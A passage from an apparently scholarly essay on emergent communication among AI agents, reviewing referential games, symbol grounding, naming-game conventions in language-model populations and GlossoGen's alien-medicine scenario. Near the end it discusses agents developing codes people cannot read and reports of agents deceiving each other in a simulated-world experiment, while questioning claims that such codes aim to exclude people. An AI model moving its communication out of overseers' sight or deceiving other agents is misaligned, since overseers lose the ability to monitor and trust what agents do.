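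When both agents see the same photographs, they win by choosing the right picture, and the real objects in the photographs don't affect the result. In a later summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model that receives pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. Agents that play with identical photographs don't seem to have such a history, which fits their success when the pictures are only noise. If the agents see different photographs of the same kind of thing, winning depends at least on what the pictures show. When agents receive a list of attributes instead, the entry for "red" has no causal connection to anything red, so the symbol can at most be about the entry. The case for signals about real objects is strongest for the robots that pointed at samples on a table, although their world contained little except colours.

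### Signals that guide action

The receiver in a referential game uses a signal only to choose among candidates. *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives agents more to do in its Foraging Games. Two agents move about a five-by-five grid. Each sees only the three-by-three area around itself and can't see the other agent. The grid contains two items with different scores, and each agent sees only one of the scores. To win, both must pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, within ten steps.

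At every step, each agent moves or tries to pick something up, and also sends one of four symbols. If they win, both agents get 1 point plus a bonus for speed, which is 0.4 for a pair that needs six steps. If they lose, both lose a point. Each agent has its own neural network with a memory and learns only from its own experience.

The researchers tested the trained agents with scores not used in training. They also paired each agent with a copy of itself.

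| Training | Success with other agents (%) | Success with a copy of itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 98.7 | 6.5 |
| Two agents, sometimes playing with themselves | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Three agents | 97.7 | 94.4 |

The agents in the first row understood their partner's signals but not their own. Adding a third agent almost entirely prevented this. In a ring of 15 agents where each trained only with its two neighbours and itself, success fell gradually as the distance between partners increased.

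To measure how much the messages helped, the researchers used rounds in which both scores were high, so that neither agent could tell from its own item which was better. Agents with messages won 85 per cent of these rounds. Agents trained without messages won 40 per cent, or 60 per cent if they could see each other, presumably because a partner's movements also conveyed some information.

In another game, two items appear at different times while the agents cannot move, and the agents must later collect them in the order they appeared. They can exchange messages only when on adjacent squares. Groups of three won 97.5 per cent of the rounds they played together. A simple classifier using the messages predicted better than chance where and when the items had appeared. The researchers conclude that the agents can refer to things that are out of sight or in the past, an ability linguists call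 displacement.

The success rates are good evidence that the signals guided action, but the evidence about what the signals referred to is less clear. A message that means "go to the top left" also carries information about where an item is, so the classifier would succeed whether the signals described the items or directed the partner. In the game with scores, the classifier also used messages from the whole round, including those that agents sent on their way to an item.

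### Does acting add anything to naming?

The game with scores could be rewritten as a referential game. Each agent would see one score, exchange symbols with the other, and then have to name the same item as the other. The agents would still need some way to compare the scores, so their signals might be about much the same things as before. But they would no longer need to remember places or arrive together, and they couldn't learn from each other's movements.

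Acting adds more when it reveals something that looking can't. An agent that only sees boxes can't find out which are too heavy to lift, so it has no reason to develop a signal for "heavy" unless heavy boxes also look different. Many human categories depend on such properties, or on what people can do with a thing. Foraging Games don't test this, because the agents can read an item's score without picking the item up. The games also take place in a simulation, so they don't satisfy Steels's first premise, and the experimenters set the reward.

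Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A language model's words don't gain new meanings just because a separate program turns its commands into a robot's movements. In their summary, they treat more recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as a more interesting case. These models learn from images, language, the robot's bodily states and its actions together, and training keeps some of their internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result. On this account, acting matters if its consequences shape what the agent learns. Naming objects can meet the same requirement if a wrong name has consequences in the world.

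### Learning language from text alone

Language models raise Harnad's problem again, because many of them learned language only from text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that meaning can't be learned from the form of language alone. They imagined two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers. They said the octopus couldn't give a suitable reply to a question about building a coconut catapult, because it has never seen a coconut.

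Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The argument can therefore no longer rest on an observable failure, but one can still ask whether the octopus's answers, even if perfect, would mean anything to it. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate. Signals in language games don't obviously have meaning under this definition either, since a sender that emits symbol 3 because of past rewards may have no more intention to communicate than the octopus does.

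The argument for games is that using a word has consequences. *Visually Grounded Language Learning* proposes that machines learn the meanings of symbols through goal-directed conversations in surroundings they can see and act on. An agent that uses the wrong word then ends up with the wrong object. A model that only predicts text makes an error when its next word differs from the author's, even if the author was wrong about the world.

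On the opposing view, text is already connected to the world because the people who wrote it were. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, through long chains of instruments, books and other people's reports. A similar indirect connection through text gives language models the information that reference requires. Reference also requires the right history, which can come from further training that rewards accurate answers, because accuracy depends on how things are. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains. For example, models that learned to predict moves in a board game developed internal states that track the board and affect their predictions.

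Harnad replied that not all words can be grounded indirectly. A blind person can learn about colours from other people, but only because she has already grounded some other words directly in her own experience. In his view, a language model has no such words unless it is also a robot that can recognise and handle the things they stand for.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the argument from further training. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, whereas a language model is rewarded when human raters like its answer, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. This matters because training would favour a false answer that all the raters believed. It is less of a problem when a computer runs the model's code and checks the result, since no rater has to approve it, but such checks cover only a small part of what people talk about.

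Wojciech Kryszak also replies, in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, that engineers tune even simple industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for reference, reference is very common. The two philosophers can accept much of this, because they don't claim that a system whose states refer to things must understand language or have a mind.

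The dictionary example suggests a way to combine the two kinds of learning. A machine could learn around 1,000 words through interaction and the rest from text. Some evidence suggests that a few direct links can go a long way. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3 saw examples of how some colour words correspond to amounts of red, green and blue, and could then give suitable amounts for other colour words. (It might also have learned some of these numbers from text.)

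Agents that invent their own signals are poorly suited to provide those first words, because their categories often differ from human ones. What a model had read about "dog" would be of little use for a symbol that covers dogs indoors. The machine would have to play language games with people, or with agents that already use human words, and would take its categories from an existing language. By Steels's standard, its meanings would again come from humans, as they do for every child who learns to talk.

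## Games between language models

Wittgenstein thought Augustine had described a child learning to speak as if it had arrived in a foreign country already knowing another language. The description suits a language model quite well, because before its first game the model has learned from text how people use "red", "square" and thousands of other words. Two models may need a new code, but they don't have to discover the distinctions that the code expresses.

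Games between language models can therefore show how agents build conventions on concepts they already have, but not how concepts first arise. People build such conventions all the time. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a new visitor to meet "on the eighth floor patio of the computer science building" and, for the second visit, only needs to say "the patio".

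### Pretraining as a confound

Suppose two language models invent a code with one symbol for colour and another for shape. The cause might be a small vocabulary, the need to teach the code to new partners, or the models' exposure to a great deal of English, which also has separate words for colour and shape. The last explanation can't apply to untaught agents, so Bailey and colleagues hold that only such agents can test where compositional structure comes from. They accept that language models are useful for studying how a language changes over time and between generations.

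They also contrast the unsurprising text that a language model learns to produce with the informative, clear and truthful messages that a cooperative game rewards. This difference need not last, because researchers can put a language model in a game and train it to be understood, although they can't remove the English it has already learned.

Language models are, however, in some ways more realistic players than untaught agents. Volunteers in laboratory studies of language evolution also already speak a compositional language, so those studies have much the same confound. And as Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) points out, agents built on language models already work together on software and other projects, so the conventions they form are worth studying whether or not those conventions resemble a first language.

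### Agreeing on a letter

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) adapts the naming game to groups of 24 agents that all run on the same language model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions in its prompt, but it isn't told that it belongs to a group and gets no reward for agreement across the group.

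The researchers say they build on Wittgenstein's "general model of linguistic conventions", which is a loose reading of the *Philosophical Investigations*. The letters don't name anything, and the agents can use them only for the matching itself, so the experiment studies convention without addressing meaning.

Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each settled on one letter as their convention within about 15 population rounds, a unit that adjusts for group size. Groups running on Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

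Some letters won much more often than others. When the list included the whole alphabet, the group ended with A because single agents overwhelmingly started with it. But a group could also favour a letter that its members did not favour at first. With only Q and M to choose from, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history picked M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The preference appeared by the third interaction. The table shows how often an agent that had completed two interactions picked the letter its latest partner had used.

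| Agent's first two interactions | When the partner's letter was M (%) | When the partner's letter was Q (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Loss, win | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Win, loss | 93.6 | 84.1 |
| Loss, loss | 84.8 | 45.1 |

After two losses, the agent usually followed its partner to M, but followed it to Q less than half the time. An agent that treated the letters alike would have the same number in both columns. Averaged over all eight histories, this agent picked M 56 per cent of the time. Later agents then saw M more often in successful rounds, which further strengthened the preference for M.

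Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because agents without a history don't have it. But the table describes how single agents respond to given histories, so in that sense the bias is individual, though testing an agent's first move wasn't enough to reveal it.

The bias also affects how easily a group gives up a convention. The researchers took groups that had agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent. Replacing the favoured letter took more committed agents than replacing the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started in agreement on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. For comparison, the researchers cite an experiment with people that supports a threshold of about 25 per cent.

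So there doesn't seem to be one critical size for language models in general. As in Lewis's game, the payoffs don't favour either convention, but one convention is much more stable than the other because the agents respond to them differently.

### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in this experiment. The scientific literature on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so the agents may only be reproducing what it describes. To check, Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most identified a coordination game and the strategy of repeating a choice after it succeeds. Fewer, though still many, predicted that the whole group would converge.

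They also object that the simulation's code removes the other options after a match, which would make agreement almost automatic. But in the published description of the method, agents see the full list of letters every time.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that recognising a game doesn't determine how a model will play it, and that the strength and direction of the collective bias differ from model to model. The second point is stronger, because an agent might learn from a textbook to stick with a successful letter, but not to prefer M to Q.

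The obvious strategy does not guarantee agreement either. After one interaction, the agents almost always kept a letter that had won and switched to their partner's letter if they had lost. If they followed only this rule, an agent with Q and an agent with M would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Agreement therefore depended on how the models responded to longer histories, and they are less likely to have found those responses in a textbook.

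Still, the objection limits what the experiment can explain. Language models that can describe a coordination game when asked are closer to Lewis's rational players than to urn learners. Their behaviour is evidence about how agents that already understand coordination play such games, but much weaker evidence about how creatures without any conventions acquired their first. Barrie and Törnberg note that a similar problem can arise with human subjects, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts in these games.

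### Why messages get shorter

People who refer to the same thing repeatedly soon need fewer words. Language models don't usually shorten their descriptions unprompted. According to Vaduguru and colleagues, earlier work found that even highly capable models kept producing detailed descriptions long after these had stopped being useful.

Vaduguru and colleagues trained the habit into Gemma 3, a model that can process images. A sender and a receiver, both based on this model, saw the same four pictures and played 20 rounds, with each picture as the target five times. In each round, the sender produced four descriptions of the target, and the receiver guessed the target from each one. The training then favoured the shortest description that had led to a correct guess over all the others.

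Training never compared a description with earlier descriptions of the same picture, so it didn't directly reward the sender for using fewer words as the game went on. But once the receiver has matched a long description to a picture, the shortest description that succeeds may be just a fragment of the earlier one.

The trained sender then played with people, using pictures that were not in its training data. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41 per cent shorter while its partners' success rose by about 15 per cent. With tangrams, abstract shapes that have no standard names, messages became 29 per cent shorter and success rose by 27 per cent. In one game, the sender stopped mentioning kites because two of the pictures contained them.

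Both parts of the reward were necessary. Messages became 7 per cent longer over the course of a game when only success counted, and were short but often failed when only length counted. Because the researchers changed the reward and kept the model and the game the same, this is good evidence that the reward caused the difference. It would not be surprising if people shortened their messages for the same reasons, but the experiment doesn't show that they do.

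Brevity can also help when a model reasons about a problem instead of describing a picture. In *When LLMs Develop Languages*, compact symbolic notations made the text that models generated three to six times shorter, with accuracy close to that of ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Two models that cannot learn

Vaduguru and colleagues changed their model's weights. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) kept the weights fixed and used two models from different companies. This rules out the possibility that the models agree on a code only because they are copies of each other.

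The 4,096 objects were strings of four letters, each with eight possible values. The sender described an object with 12 symbols from an alphabet of two, which also allows 4,096 messages. The receiver then chose among eight candidates. Both agents found out whether they had won, but the receiver didn't learn the right answer after a mistake. Each agent had a prompt containing its instructions and its last 19 rounds. Between rounds of play, a separate program for each agent examined that agent's results and rewrote its instructions.

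The agents could solve this game by giving each letter its own block of three symbols, because three symbols with two options each can distinguish eight values. Successful pairs developed such a code and could use it for objects they had not seen before. The code still worked when the researchers removed the record of recent rounds, because the rewritten prompts contained the rules in plain text.

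A second game ruled out separate blocks. Its objects had three letters with six possible values, and its messages had only eight symbols, one fewer than three blocks would need. There are 216 objects and 256 possible messages, however, so a code can still give each object its own message. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the letters, numbered from 0 to 5, the sender can treat the object as a number in base six,

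$$n=36a+6b+c$$

and then write $n$ in binary. The object 2, 0, 5 becomes 77, for example, and its message is 01001101.

At first the pair did little better than chance. The researchers then penalised the sender for giving two objects the same message, kept successful rounds in the receiver's record, and improved the sender's instructions before the receiver's. With these changes, the pair developed a place-value code that extended to new objects in some runs, but still failed in others.

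This code is perfectly systematic, but it would score poorly on topographic similarity. The objects 3, 3, 1 and 3, 3, 2 differ only in their last value, but they are numbered 127 and 128, so their messages, 01111111 and 10000000, differ in every position. Like some of the codes that untaught agents develop, this one can work for new objects without each symbol standing for a feature.

It also illustrates the confound, because converting between number bases is standard school mathematics and presumably appeared many times in the models' training data. The experiment shows that two models can find a shared use for place value under very limited feedback, but an untaught pair would have had to invent place value first.

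### Passing on an artificial language

Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2025), in *Searching for Structure*, gave language models an artificial vocabulary in which similar meanings did not have similar words. Pairs of models learned the vocabulary and used it in a referential game. With use, the words became more structured, and the models communicated successfully. When the researchers also passed the languages from one generation of models to the next, the languages became easier to learn, as in experiments with people. But some vocabularies became degenerate, with the same signals reused for too many different things.

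Pretraining is an obvious explanation for the added structure, since a model that has learned English may tend to give similar things related names. It doesn't explain the degenerate vocabularies well, because English vocabulary isn't degenerate. These are more plausibly an effect of transmission, which favours languages that are easy to learn, and a language with one word for everything is the easiest. Iterated learning on its own had a similar effect on Carlsson and colleagues' colour words. The degenerate vocabularies are therefore better evidence than the added structure that transmission itself changes a language.

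*Shaping Shared Languages (2025)*, a follow-up, compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. According to *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, all three kinds of pair developed working vocabularies, and mixed pairs produced more human-like conventions. This suggests that people and models have different preferences, and that a human partner can make the shared code more human-like.

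### GlossoGen and the ailing alien

The games so far give the players little to talk about. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing language models in more elaborate scenarios. In the main one, a cube-shaped alien called a Veyru, which emits sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger is with the patient but doesn't know Veyru medicine, so they have to describe the symptoms to a doctor and carry out the doctor's instructions. The Veyru gets worse if the two take too long to communicate. Another scenario is a spot-the-difference game.

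The agents began in ordinary English and moved away from it over repeated rounds. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand (2026)* describes an instruction that started as a full sentence and shrank to "@D8fB" several rounds later. The other agent understood the code and acted on it, though such codes can be hard for people to read.

The agents had to be under pressure to communicate efficiently, run on strong models, and have a "postmortem" between rounds in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions. The need for efficiency pressure fits the finding of Vaduguru and colleagues that message length and success must both count, since long messages and misunderstood messages both harm the Veyru.

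New agents could learn an existing code by seeing it used, and they took an active part in learning it. Weaker models that could not have invented the code could also learn it. The researchers conclude that language models may be capable of cumulative cultural evolution, in which a group builds on achievements that some of its members could not have produced. The transmission results support the first step of this process, but leave open whether such codes keep improving over many generations.

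In the month GlossoGen appeared, the newspaper stories *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (Euronews, 2026) and *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reported on a different study, an experiment by the start-up Emergence. Agents based on eight models spent 16 days in simulated worlds. In some of these worlds, up to half of the messages were unintelligible to people.

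Both headlines imply that the agents wanted to hide something from people. GlossoGen does not support this, because its agents produced opaque messages without being told to write in code or needing to hide anything. El País also reports episodes of deliberate deception in the Emergence worlds, but agents can deceive each other in plain English. To show that a code served to exclude people, researchers would need evidence such as agents using it more when they believed a person was reading.

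### A new language or encoded English?

A message like "@D8fB" could come from a new language or be very compressed English. Simpler inventions show the difference. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, GPT-4o had to describe a picture in a single word so that a receiver could find it among ten. It coined words for 14 per cent of photographs and 46 per cent of flags. The words for photographs included "Surfdog" and "Laptopcat", which any English speaker can decode, while those for flags included "blorple", whose meaning has to be explained.

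Even "blorple" might not name a new category. If each character of "@D8fB" stands for an English word, the agents have new labels for old categories, much like a telegraph code.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the languages are compositional and "morphologically productive", meaning that agents can build new words from meaningful parts. They also found that the languages differ so much from English that people can't understand them. These findings rule out a fixed list of abbreviations, but not a systematic shorthand for English, which would also be compositional and productive because English is.

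The postmortem makes encoded English more likely because it lets GlossoGen's agents, unlike untaught agents, agree in English on what a sign will mean. Newcomers learned the code from use alone, so it no longer depended on these agreements. But a newcomer that knows English may learn a sign by working out what it is short for, as people do with unfamiliar abbreviations in text messages.

Researchers could make the alien scenario a sharper test by designing the illness so that the right treatment depends on an odd combination of sounds and colours for which English has no short expression. They could then see whether the agents come to use a single sign for all the symptoms that need this treatment, and whether a newcomer who has learned the sign only from its use applies it to a new symptom of the same kind. If so, the agents would have drawn a distinction that they did not get from English,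 although they would still have used English concepts of sound, colour and illness to draw it.
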